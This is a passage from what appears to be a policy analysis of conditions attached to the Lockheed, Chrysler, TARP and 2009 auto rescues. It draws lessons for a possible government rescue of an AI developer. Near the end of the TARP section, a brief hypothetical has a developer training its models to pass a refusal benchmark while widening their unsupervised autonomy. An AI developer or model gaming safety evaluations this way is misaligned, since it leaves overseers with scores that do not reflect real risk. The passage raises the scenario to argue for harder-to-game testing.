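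Senator William Proxmire, who chaired the Banking Committee, asked GAO to find out who had received the money. Lockheed refused to give GAO the names. Its finance chief argued in a letter that the inspection rights existed to protect repayment and that the names would not help with that. He added that publicity could put $1.5 billion of foreign orders at risk and so make repayment less likely.

GAO had the better legal case because the guarantee contract let it inspect whatever it alone judged necessary or appropriate in connection with the loan. But Staats (1976) told the committee in *GAO Report on Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* that GAO had no subpoena power, so it could not get the records quickly. The SEC did have subpoena power and obtained documents through a federal court, which then restricted whom the SEC could show them to.

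The Board did not ask for the names either. In testimony that accompanies *Current Assessment of Lockheed's Financial Situation* (Porter and Albrecht, 1976), Simon said that it did not need such details to judge whether Lockheed could repay. The Board was more interested in future conduct, and Simon said that at its insistence Lockheed had agreed to stop all improper payments. The company had also banned commissions to foreign officials and secret funds outside its normal accounts, and it would certify every month that it was obeying both rules. Lockheed had just replaced its chairman too, though Simon did not claim credit for that.

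Proxmire wanted the Board to set a timetable for reducing the loans. He feared that without one, the Board would have to choose in 1978 between extending the guarantee and bankrupting Lockheed. Simon replied that a strict schedule would probably force the same choice sooner, and compared it to squeezing "blood out of a turnip". He was probably right about Lockheed's finances, but a lender that says this in public cannot credibly threaten to call in the loan over bribery.

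In September 1976, more than a year after the disclosure, the Board and Lockheed amended the guarantee agreement so that an improper payment, or a failure to follow the new company policy, could count as a default. Staats' auditors reviewed Lockheed's vetting of its consultants and found it adequate in 59 of 60 cases. In the other case, Lockheed had paid about $660,000 to a firm while one of the firm's principals was a government official in the country concerned.

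The auditors also found that Lockheed's new review committee had not examined 28 consultants hired before the policy. Lockheed had linked one of them to earlier questionable payments, and that consultant had since received another $231,000, which the company's lawyers considered proper. Staats judged that Lockheed was generally carrying out the policy but warned that the company could not control what a consultant did with the money.

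The default clause lasted 13 months. By April 1977 Lockheed had $80 million of guaranteed loans left, according to GAO's *Implementation of Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1977). On October 14 Lockheed replaced the guarantee with a private credit line, and the termination agreement ended all the government's rights under the guarantee. The guarantee was a success as a loan program, since the government had collected $26.5 million in fees and paid the banks nothing. Two months after the guarantee ended, President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The law made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials, whether or not they owed the government anything.

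The Board changed Lockheed's procedures, although its statute gave it no explicit duty to do so. But it acted only after the bribes became public, and it left the investigation of past payments to the SEC and a committee of Lockheed's outside directors. The Board's contribution is also hard to measure, because the SEC, Congress and several foreign governments were investigating Lockheed at the same time, and the company might have reformed without pressure from the Board.

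The SEC's seat on the Board also created a conflict of interest. Williams (1977), the SEC's chairman, told the Treasury that he was staying out of the Board's work because his agency was investigating Lockheed, and he proposed giving his seat to the Comptroller General. The official who runs federal AI testing would face a similar conflict on a rescue board. That official might have to report findings that could bankrupt a company that, as a lender, they would want to survive.

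### The Chrysler act

The U.S. Congress' *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* (1980) became law on January 7, 1980. It gave the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, a seat on a new board with the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. This avoided the SEC's problem, but it meant that GAO would audit a program its own head helped to run.

The act allowed up to $1.5 billion of guarantees. The Board first had to approve an overall commitment, and could then issue guarantees under it one at a time. Before approving the commitment, it needed a four-year operating plan showing that Chrysler could survive without federal help after 1983, an energy-saving plan, and a financing plan with at least $1.43 billion from sources other than federally guaranteed loans. Employees had to give up pay and benefits on top of that.

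| Source | Minimum | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US banks and other creditors | $500 million | $400 million of new loans, $100 million of concessions on old debt |
| Foreign lenders | $150 million | New loans |
| Chrysler itself | $300 million | Sales of assets |
| State, local and other governments | $250 million | Aid or concessions |
| Suppliers and dealers | $180 million | At least $50 million as capital |
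| Investors | $50 million | Purchases of new shares |
| Union members | $462.5 million | Lower pay and benefits over three years |
| Other employees | $125 million | Concessions |

The contributions add up to just over $2 billion. The union had already agreed to $203 million of its share in October 1979, before the act passed. In return for the cuts, Chrysler had to put at least $162.5 million of new stock into a fund for its employees over four years. Lenders' help counted only if it went beyond what they had promised by October 17, 1979, and they could not meet their quota by swapping old loans for guaranteed ones.

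Each of these groups wanted the others to pay, so Congress made the contributions a precondition. A group that held out for better terms risked losing the whole rescue. The Board could move amounts between the first six rows but could not lower their total. Officials negotiating with a bank could therefore truthfully say that any relief for it would have to come from someone else, which partly answers the credibility problem.

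It still could not make anyone give up more than the rescue was worth to them. GAO warned that creditors should not be expected to accept larger losses than they would suffer in bankruptcy. The same limit applies in the neocloud example, but in a shared-sacrifice rescue it applies to each creditor separately, so one group with a good alternative to the rescue can hold up the rest.

The act also limited Chrysler's guaranteed debt at any time to the amount of outside assistance and employee concessions the company had already received. If these came to $600 million, Chrysler could owe no more than $600 million in guaranteed loans, even if others had promised further aid.

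### Refusing the next drawing

The Board approved the full commitment on May 10, 1980, with a first guarantee of $500 million, according to a Senate Banking Committee hearing record (1980). Meeting the preconditions had taken four months, which would be long enough for an AI developer to hire outside evaluators and give them access.

Each time Chrysler needed a guarantee to raise cash, the Board had to decide again that the company could not borrow on reasonable terms elsewhere, was following its plans, and was reasonably likely to repay. The Board also had to send Congress its reasons at least 15 days before issuing each guarantee. Chrysler drew a total of $1.2 billion in 1980 and 1981, leaving $300 million of the authorized guarantees unused.

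Guaranteeing the loans in stages gave the Board more than one chance to refuse, but by the second drawing the government already stood to lose up to $500 million if Chrysler failed. Officials who wanted to enforce a safety condition this way would need to keep the later installments large enough to matter to the company.

Once the Board had issued a guarantee, it could not revoke it against an honest lender, because banks would otherwise have been foolish to rely on it. The Board's remaining sanction was to make Chrysler repay the loans. For every contract worth $10 million or more, the Board had to certify that the contract would not endanger repayment or conflict with Chrysler's plans. If it could not, all the guaranteed loans fell due. This penalty was so severe that the Board had a strong reason to certify the contract.

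The Chrysler act provided stronger access to records than the Lockheed law. The Board could inspect any company document, whether or not it bore on repayment. Chrysler had to agree in writing to GAO audits before it received a guarantee, and the Board could go to court to enforce the agreement. However, the Board had to investigate misconduct only if it affected Chrysler's ability to repay, so it might still not have had to investigate bribes that brought in profitable orders.

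### Repayment and the warrants

The act required the Board to get compensation for the government's risk as far as feasible. The Board had to charge a fee of at least 0.5% a year, and it could also contract for a share of any gains if Chrysler recovered. GAO later explained that a fee large enough to cover the risk would have drained too much cash from a company that was short of it. The Board also took warrants, which cost Chrysler nothing in 1980 and gave the government the right to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each.

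Chrysler paid off the guaranteed loans in August 1983, although the act gave it until the end of 1990. By then its shares were worth far more than $13. The company wanted the government to give up the warrants cheaply, since taxpayers had lost nothing and had already collected fees. The government auctioned them instead, and Chrysler bought them in September for about $311 million, roughly a quarter of the amount guaranteed.

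Chrysler's complaint was weak. The warrants were part of the government's compensation for taking a risk that private lenders had refused in 1980. If Chrysler had failed, the warrants would have been worthless and the government would have owed the banks up to $1.2 billion. The government was reasonable to collect when Chrysler survived.

The warrants survived repayment because they did not depend on the loan. Most of the other continuing conditions, including the ban on dividends, the yearly plans and the review of large contracts, depended on it and ended with the guarantees. By then lenders had met the preconditions by making concessions, and employees by accepting three years of lower pay. The act did not let either group recover what it had given up.

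### How much the rescue explains Chrysler's recovery

Chrysler's return to profit made the rescue look like a model for industrial policy. Reason's *Lemon Aid* (1983) rejected this lesson and attributed it to myths about the company's finances. Heritage Foundation's *The Chrysler Bail-Out Bust* criticized the rescue by arguing that Chrysler had in effect gone bankrupt, because it had renegotiated its debts and its creditors had taken large losses, much as they would have in chapter 11. But those losses came from the preconditions in the act, which also suggests that the preconditions had a real effect.

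Other critics credit the economy and limits on imports for Chrysler's recovery. In 1981 Japan, under American pressure, agreed to limit car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, which let all the Detroit carmakers charge more. Interest rates then fell, and car sales picked up strongly in 1983. Ford, which had no federal guarantee, also returned to profit that year. Chrysler's earlier record supports this explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979*, the company had usually lost heavily in recessions and earned high profits in good times.

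The critics are probably right that the market's recovery did more for Chrysler's profits than the conditions did. But Chrysler first had to survive until 1983, and it had started from a much weaker position than Ford. The guarantee gave it three more years, and the market recovered in that time. The conditions would have looked much worse if the recession had lasted until 1985. Three years of federal supervision could not be expected to reverse the decline in Chrysler's share of the American market, which fell from 16% in 1967 to 8.6% in 1980. The company needed a second rescue in 2009.

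### The energy plan

The energy-saving plan was the closest thing in the Chrysler act to an AI safety condition, because it served a public purpose beyond repayment. Chrysler had to produce the plan before it could receive a guarantee. The act required the plan to focus on the national need to use less oil and to be feasible for Chrysler. But the act set no fuel-economy target, and the Board decided whether the plan was satisfactory.

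Chrysler's cars became more fuel-efficient, but the plan probably committed the company mostly to what it was already doing. Its compact K-cars, the Dodge Aries and the Plymouth Reliant, reached dealers in the autumn of 1980. A new car takes years to develop, so Chrysler had designed these models well before the act. A 1975 law already required carmakers to raise their average fuel economy, and many buyers wanted smaller cars after the oil price rise of 1979. The plan may still have discouraged Chrysler from cutting its small-car program to save cash.

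A condition written this way is easy to satisfy. An AI developer could likewise submit a "satisfactory" safety plan that described its existing practices. To get more, Congress would have to name a result the company had not already planned to deliver, such as an outside test of each new model, and make every payment depend on it.

In the Chrysler act, Congress ordered a study of vehicle safety but did not require Chrysler to make safer cars. It told the transportation secretary to examine whether Chrysler could build and sell a car like the experimental safety vehicles the government had been developing, and whether federal purchases could help create a market for such a car. It also asked the Board to consider how far companies rescued in the future should have to follow other government policies in return for aid.

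## Conditions that end on repayment: the bank rescues of 2008 and 2009

Officials spent months working out terms for Lockheed and Chrysler, but in the autumn of 2008 the Treasury had only days to deal with hundreds of banks, so it offered them nearly identical contracts. Most of the conditions lasted only as long as the Treasury held its investment, and most of the largest banks had repaid within 14 months.

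### The Capital Purchase Program

In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) so that the Treasury could buy bad mortgages and related securities from banks. Markets were falling too fast for that, so within two weeks the Treasury decided to invest in the banks directly. It put $204.9 billion into 707 institutions through the Capital Purchase Program, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), an audit by the special inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP). Other TARP money went to the insurer AIG and to carmakers.

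The program was meant to strengthen the banks' capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors and other creditors. The Treasury bought preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend ahead of common shares but usually carries no votes. Each bank could receive between 1% and 3% of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. Risk-weighting counts a risky loan at full value and a safe asset, such as a government bond, at little or nothing.

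The dividend was 5% a year for the first five years and 9% after that. The Treasury also took warrants on common stock worth 15% of its investment. A bank that received the full $25 billion at first owed $1.25 billion a year in dividends and gave the Treasury warrants on $3.75 billion of stock. Hunton & Williams' *A Look At TARP* (2008), written for the law firm's clients, called these terms cheap by the standards of the market at the time. For three years, a bank that had not repaid the Treasury needed its consent to raise the common dividend or buy back shares, so that the owners could not take cash out while public money was going in.

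On October 13, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson met the heads of nine large banks, who agreed to take $125 billion between them. Participation was officially voluntary, but officials pressured the largest banks to take part, according to *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015). The nine banks signed substantively identical terms, according to WilmerHale's *Troubled Asset Relief Program Update* (2008). A commercial lender would have charged the weaker banks more. But if only weak banks had accepted, taking the money would have marked a bank as troubled, and its creditors might have pulled their funding.

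Uniform terms limited what the Treasury could ask for. Healthy banks could still raise private money, so the terms had to be mild enough for them to sign, and the weakest banks got the same terms. Citigroup, which could hardly have refused any conditions, received $25 billion on the standard terms in October and was close to failure by late November. The Treasury then gave it another $20 billion and guaranteed part of the losses on a $306 billion pool of its assets.

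Uniformity did not fully hide which banks were weak, either. By early 2009 some recipients were complaining that the program itself carried a stigma.

### No lending target

The Treasury said the program would increase the flow of credit to businesses and consumers, but the contract did not require any bank to lend a particular amount. A target would have been hard to set. Fewer good borrowers want loans in a recession, so a bank with a quota might have had to lend to risky borrowers, and bad loans had caused the crisis. Regulators were also telling the same banks to hold more capital. A strict quota would have discouraged healthy banks from joining, too.

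In February 2009 the inspector general asked recipients what they had done with the money. SIGTARP (2009) reported the answers of 360 banks in the Capital Purchase Program, which could name more than one use:

| Reported use | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Lending | 83% |
| Capital cushion and other reserves | 43% |
| Investments, mostly mortgage securities with federal backing | 31% |
| Repaying debt | 14% |
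| Buying other banks or their assets | 4% |

The contract did not require banks to keep the money separate from their other funds, and only 44 said they had. Most banks could not say how much extra lending the money had produced. The auditors did not check the banks' answers, but they thought regular reports would be useful and urged the Treasury to require them.

The Treasury refused, arguing that nobody can trace a dollar through a bank and that, even if someone could, the bank might have made the same loan without the aid. *Questions from Senator Grassley* (Grassley, 2009) quoted the Treasury's view that such reports would not be "meaningful". In September the inspector general, Barofsky (2009), told senators that taxpayers were still not learning what most recipients were doing with their money.

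The Treasury was right that the reports could not prove what the aid had caused. Nearly every bank makes loans, so it is unsurprising that 83% of them listed lending as a use. Measuring the aid's effect requires comparing banks that received it with similar banks that did not. The economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura later did this and found no significant difference in the volume of lending. But the reports would have shown Congress, at little cost, which banks were buying competitors or paying off creditors.

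A rescue that required an AI developer to spend some of the aid on safety research would have the same problem. The developer could use the aid to pay the safety researchers it already employed, and spend the money this freed on training a larger model.

### From weak pay rules to strict ones

The Treasury's first pay rules, issued in October 2008, covered only a bank's five most senior executives. The bank had to recover bonuses paid on the basis of materially false accounts, could not make large severance payments, and had to check that its incentives did not encourage excessive risks. The rules did not cap pay, but the bank lost the tax deduction on anything above $500,000 per executive. A $5 million salary would have cost it about $1.6 million in extra tax, at the 35% rate of the time.

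Congress tightened the rules in the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which became law on February 17, 2009. Bonuses could make up no more than a third of an employee's total pay, so someone with a $1 million salary could receive at most $500,000 in bonuses. The bank had to pay the bonus in stock that did not fully belong to the employee until the bank repaid the Treasury. At banks that received at least $500 million in aid, the limit covered the five senior executives and the next 20 highest-paid employees.

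The same act that gave managers a strong personal reason to take their banks out of the program also removed the main obstacle to doing so. Under the original contract, a bank could not repay for three years unless it had first raised new equity worth at least a quarter of the Treasury's investment. Congress now told the Treasury to consult the bank's regulator and then accept repayment, with no waiting period and whether or not the bank had replaced the money.

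### The repayments of 2009

Bank regulators partly restored the obstacle to repayment. Between February and April 2009 they ran stress tests on the 19 largest bank holding companies, estimating whether each would have enough capital in a recession worse than forecasters expected. They published the results on May 7. On June 1 the Federal Reserve announced that a large bank could repay the government only if it passed the test, sold new common stock, and showed that it could borrow long-term without a federal guarantee.

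Nine banks met these requirements and repaid $66.7 billion on June 17, less than eight months after the first investments. In November the Fed privately told the remaining eight that they could repay quickly if they raised at least $1 of new common stock for every $2 they returned. These figures come from SIGTARP:

| Bank | Repaid | Amount | New common stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | June 17 | $25.0 billion | $5.8 billion |
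| Goldman Sachs | June 17 | $10.0 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | June 17 | $10.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Six other large banks | June 17 | $21.7 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Bank of America | December 9 | $45.0 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Citigroup (second investment only) | December 23 | $20.0 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Wells Fargo | December 23 | $25.0 billion | $12.2 billion |

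The Fed's rule required Bank of America to raise $22.5 billion. The bank first offered $9.25 billion, and it made 11 proposals in four weeks without meeting the requirement. The regulators relented and let it count other sources of capital, such as asset sales, toward the total. Wells Fargo then asked for the same treatment. Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, called the substitutes "gimmicks" because they did not show that investors were willing to buy the bank's stock.

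Even so, regulators got the three banks that repaid in December to sell $49.1 billion of common stock, which dilutes existing shareholders and which the banks had resisted. Bank of America was so eager to leave the program that the Fed could demand large concessions in return for its permission. Officials can use a condition that managers hate as a bargaining chip, offering to lift it in exchange for something more durable.

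This worked because the Fed supervises the capital of large banks whether or not they have public money. No US regulator has comparable authority over frontier developers. If a rescued AI company offered to repay early, officials could refuse or set conditions only if the contract gave them that right, and Congress could still take it away, as it did in February 2009.

### The Special Master

In June 2009 the Treasury appointed the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg as Special Master for executive compensation. He oversaw pay at companies that had received what the Treasury classed as exceptional assistance, including AIG, Citigroup, Bank of America and General Motors. Each company needed his approval for the pay of its 25 top earners, and he generally tried to replace cash with stock that they had to hold for some time.

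Feinberg issued his first decisions on their pay in October. Bank of America left his jurisdiction in December. During negotiations, it had offered to repay $35 billion of its $45 billion at once if the Treasury removed the exceptional-assistance label. This would have freed the bank from Feinberg's supervision while it still owed $10 billion. The Fed rejected the offer because it included too little new stock.

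In January 2012 the inspector general concluded that Feinberg had not effectively reined in excessive pay at these companies, because his top priority was getting the public's money back. The companies argued that their best people would leave if he cut pay too deeply. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing on the pay rules likewise said that a bank unable to keep talented executives might struggle to repay. That may have been true in some cases, but a company can make that argument against almost any condition. An official who has to protect both the loan and a public purpose needs to know in advance which comes first.

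A frontier developer could make this argument more convincingly than a bank could, because its most valuable staff can often find work elsewhere within days. Officials would therefore have trouble keeping any safety condition that researchers dislike, such as a ban on publishing results or a long delay before release.

### Whether the pay limits drove banks out

Herb Allison, the Treasury official in charge of TARP, told the auditors that banks wanted to repay "because of executive compensation and the negative stigma TARP had". Former and current Bank of America executives said pay was only one of many factors. Their account deserves some skepticism, because executives would be unlikely to say that they had diluted their shareholders to protect their own bonuses.

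In *Escaping TARP*, Wilson and Wu (2012) studied which traits were associated with leaving the program in 2009. Banks whose chief executives had earned a lot in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. The same was true of larger publicly traded banks, banks with more capital and fewer troubled loans, and banks that raised private capital that year. The finding about pay is hard to interpret because large, successful banks pay their chief executives more and also find it easier to sell stock, so some would have left early under any pay rules. A statistical model can control for size and capital, but not for everything that makes investors trust a bank's management.

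Congress tightened the pay limits and abolished the waiting period on the same day, so a rise in repayments after February 2009 could reflect either change. The government also pushed banks to repay. Wells Fargo had planned to repay in four installments from its earnings, to avoid diluting its shareholders, until Treasury officials encouraged it to go faster.

Bayazitova and Shivdasani (2012), in *Assessing TARP*, studied which banks took the money and which repaid it. They found that strong banks tended to stay out, and that concern about executive pay led some banks to refuse the money and others to leave. The refusals are useful evidence because a bank that never took the money had no waiting period to escape and no Treasury official urging it to repay. But nobody assigned the pay rules to banks at random, and a strong bank that did not need the capital might have cited the rules as its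 reason for refusing.

The evidence makes it likely that the pay limits sped up repayment, but it does not show by how much. The limits cost the bank very little, perhaps nothing, while the stock sales that ended them cost its shareholders a good deal. But the managers whose pay was limited also decided when to repay. When officials decide how long a condition will last, they therefore have to consider its cost to the people running the company as well as to the company itself.

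An AI developer's managers might not much mind paying for outside testing from the company's budget. They would be much more irritated by a rule that let an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor working inside the company, delay the chief executive's main product. That rule might also improve safety much more, which is a reason to give it a fixed term that does not depend on the loan.

Bayazitova and Shivdasani also found that receiving government capital did little to reassure investors about a bank, but that the stress tests did reassure them. The government had described the banks receiving capital as healthy without publishing much evidence. Investors had more reason to believe the stress tests because banks could fail them. The tests gave a result for each bank, and ten of the 19 fell short, by $74.6 billion in total.

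### Better ratios and riskier loans

Regulators judged each bank mainly by its capital ratio, which compares its capital with its risk-weighted assets. A bank can improve this ratio while becoming more likely to fail, because the weights are crude. Two mortgages of the same size may count equally even if one borrower earns twice as much as the other.

A hypothetical bank has $40 million of capital and $1 billion of mortgages, which count at half their value under the capital rules. Its capital ratio is 40 ÷ 500, or 8%. The Treasury invests $15 million, which the bank keeps as cash with a risk weight of zero, so the ratio rises to 11%. The bank then gradually replaces its mortgages with riskier ones.

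| | Before the aid | After the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $40 million | $55 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | $500 million | $500 million |
| Capital ratio | 8% | 11% |
| Expected losses on the mortgages | $10 million | $30 million |
| Capital left after those losses | $30 million | $25 million |

The bank is safer by the official measure, but it has less capital left to absorb an unexpected loss. It also earns more interest in good years because riskier borrowers pay higher rates.

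Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, found that rescued banks had behaved much like this. They collected data on which banks had applied for TARP money and which had been approved, then compared how approved and denied banks changed after the decision (a difference-in-differences method). If both groups faced the same recession, its effects should largely cancel out. Their data also covered nearly all US mortgage applications from 2006 to 2010, so they could check whether the banks had become more willing to lend to risky borrowers or had merely received more applications from them.

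In a working paper that preceded the article, Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, reported these changes at approved banks relative to denied ones:

| Measure | Relative change at approved banks |
|---|---|
| Approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to income | Up 4.9 percentage points |
| Average interest yield on loans | Up 23.1% |
| Holdings of risky securities | Up 6.8% |
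| Holdings of lower-risk securities | Down 11.2% |
| Ratio of capital to assets | Up 13.6% |
| Default risk | Up 21.4% |

Most of the shift took place within asset types that the rules treated alike, so the capital ratios did not reveal it. Sosyura suggested in *Bailed-out banks issued riskier loans* (2011) that this was a strategic response to the capital rules. Making more loans instead would have lowered the ratios that regulators were watching.

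The main reason to doubt that TARP made banks take more risk is that regulators did not choose banks at random, and might have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. To address this, Duchin and Sosyura compared banks in similar financial condition and also used an instrument, a factor that affects approval but should not otherwise affect risk. Their instrument was whether a bank's location connected it to politicians on House finance committees. This instrument is imperfect because a bank with such connections may expect help in a future crisis, and might take more risk for that reason even without TARP.

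A more revealing test used banks that were approved but never received the money. Their risk rose about as much as that of similar banks that did receive it, which suggests that neither the cash nor its conditions were the main cause. The study favors moral hazard as the explanation, because approval led a bank and its creditors to expect that the government would probably protect the bank again. Banks also took about as much risk after they repaid the money and the conditions ended, so the conditions had apparently done little to restrain them.

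The study provides less evidence about the giant banks in the repayment table because its sample excluded the largest banks. Esade's *Risky business* notes this exclusion in describing later research by Del Viva and colleagues, who examined a much longer period, from 1980 to 2014, and also concluded that bailouts encourage the rescued banks to take risks.

A developer could similarly game a safety condition that relies on one score. Suppose a rescue contract required a developer's models to refuse 99% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The developer could train its models to pass that test while giving them more freedom to act without supervision, which the test does not measure. Evaluators could make this harder by changing the tests without notice and examining how the developer uses its models.

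### The case for fast repayment

The Treasury regarded the early exits as a success. Its *Monthly 105(a) Report* (2011) says the department aimed to return banks to private hands as quickly as possible. Timothy Geithner, who succeeded Paulson as Treasury secretary, told the auditors that he had deliberately pressed banks to raise private capital early: "It doesn't matter whether [the firms] thought it was in their interest."

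He had a reasonable case. The nine banks that left in June replaced preferred stock with a smaller amount of common stock, which absorbs losses better. The Fed projected that their average ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets would rise from 6.6% to 7.9%, although the broader ratio that includes preferred stock would fall from 11.1% to 9.9%. By the end of September 2011 the Treasury had collected $210.6 billion on its $204.9 billion investment. Long public ownership would also have given politicians influence over who got loans.

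The inspector general objected that the Treasury had moved too quickly. Had it waited until the market could absorb more stock, the banks might have left the program with stronger capital. *Exiting TARP* also warned that the nearly simultaneous stock sales in December 2009 could have failed, though none did. A later review, *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2018), criticized the Treasury for paying much less attention to the program's other purposes, such as supporting smaller banks that served their communities.

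About 390 institutions, many of them small, were still in the program in September 2011. Some left by moving to another government program. Central Bancorp, for example, repaid $10 million that month, partly with money from the Small Business Lending Fund, according to ProPublica's *Bailout Events for September 2011*. Through that fund, the Treasury rewarded lending without setting a quota, by charging banks a lower dividend rate if they increased their small-business lending.

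The conditions therefore lasted longest at the banks that mattered least to the financial system. The same could happen in an AI rescue, because the developer with the best-selling models would probably raise private money first and might also have the most dangerous models. The ability to raise private money is evidence that the danger from a bank has passed, but it is almost no evidence of whether an AI company's models are safe.

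The stress tests continued after the rescue because Congress put them in a separate law. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regular tests of large banks, including those that had repaid and those that had never taken public money.

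## Conditions imposed through ownership and bankruptcy: General Motors and Chrysler in 2009

The largest banks could leave TARP by selling stock to private investors. General Motors (GM) and Chrysler could not do this in 2009, because only the US and Canadian governments would lend them enough to stay in business. The Treasury took both companies through bankruptcy, pushed out senior managers and ended up owning most of GM. It then left nearly all decisions to the new management, including those about a fault in GM's cars that had already killed people.

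### The bridge loans

By early December 2008, neither GM nor Chrysler could borrow enough to pay its everyday bills. The House passed a bill to lend them $14 billion, but the Senate blocked it. President Bush then turned to TARP, although his Treasury secretary had testified a month earlier that the program was not meant for carmakers. GM received $13.4 billion in three installments and Chrysler $4 billion in one, according to the *September Oversight Report* (2009) of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress created to monitor TARP.

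Each company's loan came with targets to cut labor costs, renegotiate its payments to a trust that covered retired workers' health care, and persuade its unsecured lenders to swap two-thirds of their debt for shares. The company also had to sell its private jets, reach new agreements with dealers and suppliers by March 31, 2009, and produce a plan showing that it could repay the government and stay profitable.

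If the plan was inadequate, the Treasury could demand its money back, but the companies had already spent it on wages and parts. The Treasury's collateral was also poor, because Chrysler owed other lenders $8.9 billion that ranked ahead of the government's claim on most of Chrysler's assets.

The companies' creditors also had little reason to cooperate, because in 2008 the Treasury paid first and asked for concessions afterwards. Under the 1979 act, Chrysler's creditors had to make concessions before the company got any loan guarantees.

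### The rejected plans

President Obama assigned a small Treasury team to judge the plans, under Steven Rattner, a private equity investor, and Ron Bloom, a former banker who had advised the steelworkers' union. On March 30 Obama announced that neither plan was good enough. GM had lost about 0.7 percentage points of market share a year for three decades, but in its plan it assumed it would lose only 0.3 points a year. The team funded GM for another 60 days while it produced a harsher plan.

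The team did not believe that Chrysler could survive alone, so it gave the company 30 days to reach an agreement with the Italian carmaker Fiat, the only partner Chrysler had found. If the talks failed, the government would lend Chrysler nothing more.

Obama also announced the departure of GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner. The Treasury had no votes at GM and so no formal power to dismiss him, but it could refuse the next loan. GM borrowed another $6.36 billion over the following two months.

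The threat to let the companies go bankrupt was more believable in March than in December, because officials had started to limit the damage a bankruptcy would do. Customers might avoid a bankrupt carmaker for fear that it would not honor its warranties, so the Treasury helped set up separate funds to pay for repairs. For every $100 of expected claims, the carmaker put in $15 and the Treasury lent $110. The loans came to only $641 million, and both companies repaid them. Another program offered up to $5 billion to guarantee that parts suppliers would get paid.

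Because the government had protected customers and suppliers, it could let the old companies fail and still keep the factories running. It could protect an AI developer's customers in a similar way if it had the money and contracts ready before the talks began.

### The power of the bankruptcy lender

Most of Chrysler's senior lenders agreed to accept $2 billion for the $6.9 billion the company owed them. Holders of about 30% of the debt refused, and Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30. GM followed on June 1.

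The Bankruptcy Code does not limit the conditions that a debtor-in-possession lender can ask for. Other creditors may object, but if the judge approves the loan, its terms bind the bankrupt company. Normally the company can look for a better offer, but in the spring of 2009 the credit markets had frozen and GM needed $33.3 billion. The Treasury supplied $30.1 billion of this and Canada the rest.

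Bankruptcy also let the Treasury bypass the creditors who had resisted its earlier targets. Before the bankruptcy, it needed lenders to agree to a loss, but in a section 363 sale creditors can object and have no vote. The Treasury financed a new company, which bought the factories, brands and contracts it wanted and left the rest with the old company. The old company then divided the sale price among its creditors.

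New Chrysler paid $2 billion in cash, all of which went to the senior lenders. They all received 29 cents on the dollar, including those who had refused the deal. The sale closed 42 days after the filing. At GM, the US and Canadian governments paid mostly by canceling about $45 billion that the old company owed them, a method called a credit bid. Old GM also received shares in the new company for its unsecured creditors. The court approved the GM sale on July 5.

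| Owner | New Chrysler at the start | New Chrysler if Fiat met all its targets | New GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | 9.9% | 8% | 61% |
| Union health-care trust | 67.7% | 55% | 17.5% |
| Fiat | 20% | 35% | None |
| Canada and Ontario | 2.5% | 2% | 12% |
| Old GM, for its creditors | None | None | 10% |

The union trust's share angered Chrysler's lenders. The trust had no collateral and would normally have ranked behind them, yet it received most of the new company and a $4.6 billion note. The government replied that the trust got nothing from old Chrysler, and that new Chrysler, as the buyer, was free to offer what it liked to the workers it needed.

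The law professors Mark Roe and David Skeel argued that the sale was really a reorganization that denied creditors their vote. They and the bankruptcy scholar Barry Adler also criticized the bidding rules. A rival bidder had to take on certain debts of the old company, so the auction did not properly test what the assets were worth. The bankruptcy court found that the lenders' collateral was worth no more than the $2 billion they received, which suggests that liquidation would not have paid them more. That finding would be more convincing if there had been an open auction.

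Three Indiana pension funds took their objections to the Supreme Court, which refused to stop the sale. In December 2009 the Court vacated the appeals court's ruling, which had favored the government, because the case had become moot. The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent than it first appeared.

Four banks that had taken TARP money held about 70% of Chrysler's senior debt and did not oppose the sale. Bloom's team denied putting pressure on them. The banks may have thought that liquidation would be worse, but consent from lenders who depend on the government is weak evidence that a deal is fair.

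The Treasury could dictate terms because it was willing to lose money that a private lender would not have risked. Roe and Skeel pointed out that the governments had put $15 billion, on terms no commercial lender would have offered, into a company whose assets were valued at $2 billion.

### Fiat's milestones

Fiat put no cash into New Chrysler at first. It received an initial 20% stake in return for technology and access to its distribution network. It could earn another 15%, in steps of 5%, by meeting targets the Treasury had negotiated.

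| Target | Met |
|---|---|
| Prepare to build a fuel-efficient Fiat engine in the United States | January 2011 |
| Earn $1.5 billion from Chrysler sales outside North America, and open Fiat's foreign dealer networks to Chrysler | April 2011 |
| Prepare to build a 40-mile-per-gallon car in the United States | January 2012 |

Fiat could not take a majority of Chrysler until the company had repaid its government loans, which it did in May 2011. Fiat then bought more shares, and meeting the last milestone raised its holding to 58.5%.

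These were the most effective policy conditions in the rescue. Officials did not have to threaten anybody, because Fiat wanted the shares and got them only after delivering a result that outsiders could check. In July 2011 Fiat paid the Treasury $500 million for a 6% stake, so each step was worth roughly $400 million. Little of this came from taxpayers, since 12.7 of the 15 percentage points that Fiat could earn came out of the union trust's share and less than two out of the Treasury's.

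The targets were narrow, though. The car, the Dodge Dart, reached 40 miles per gallon only in a laboratory test, before regulators' adjustments for real driving. The most efficient version averaged 32 on the official window sticker. Fiat Chrysler stopped making the Dart in 2016. The Treasury had paid for one efficient model and had no say in what Chrysler did afterwards.

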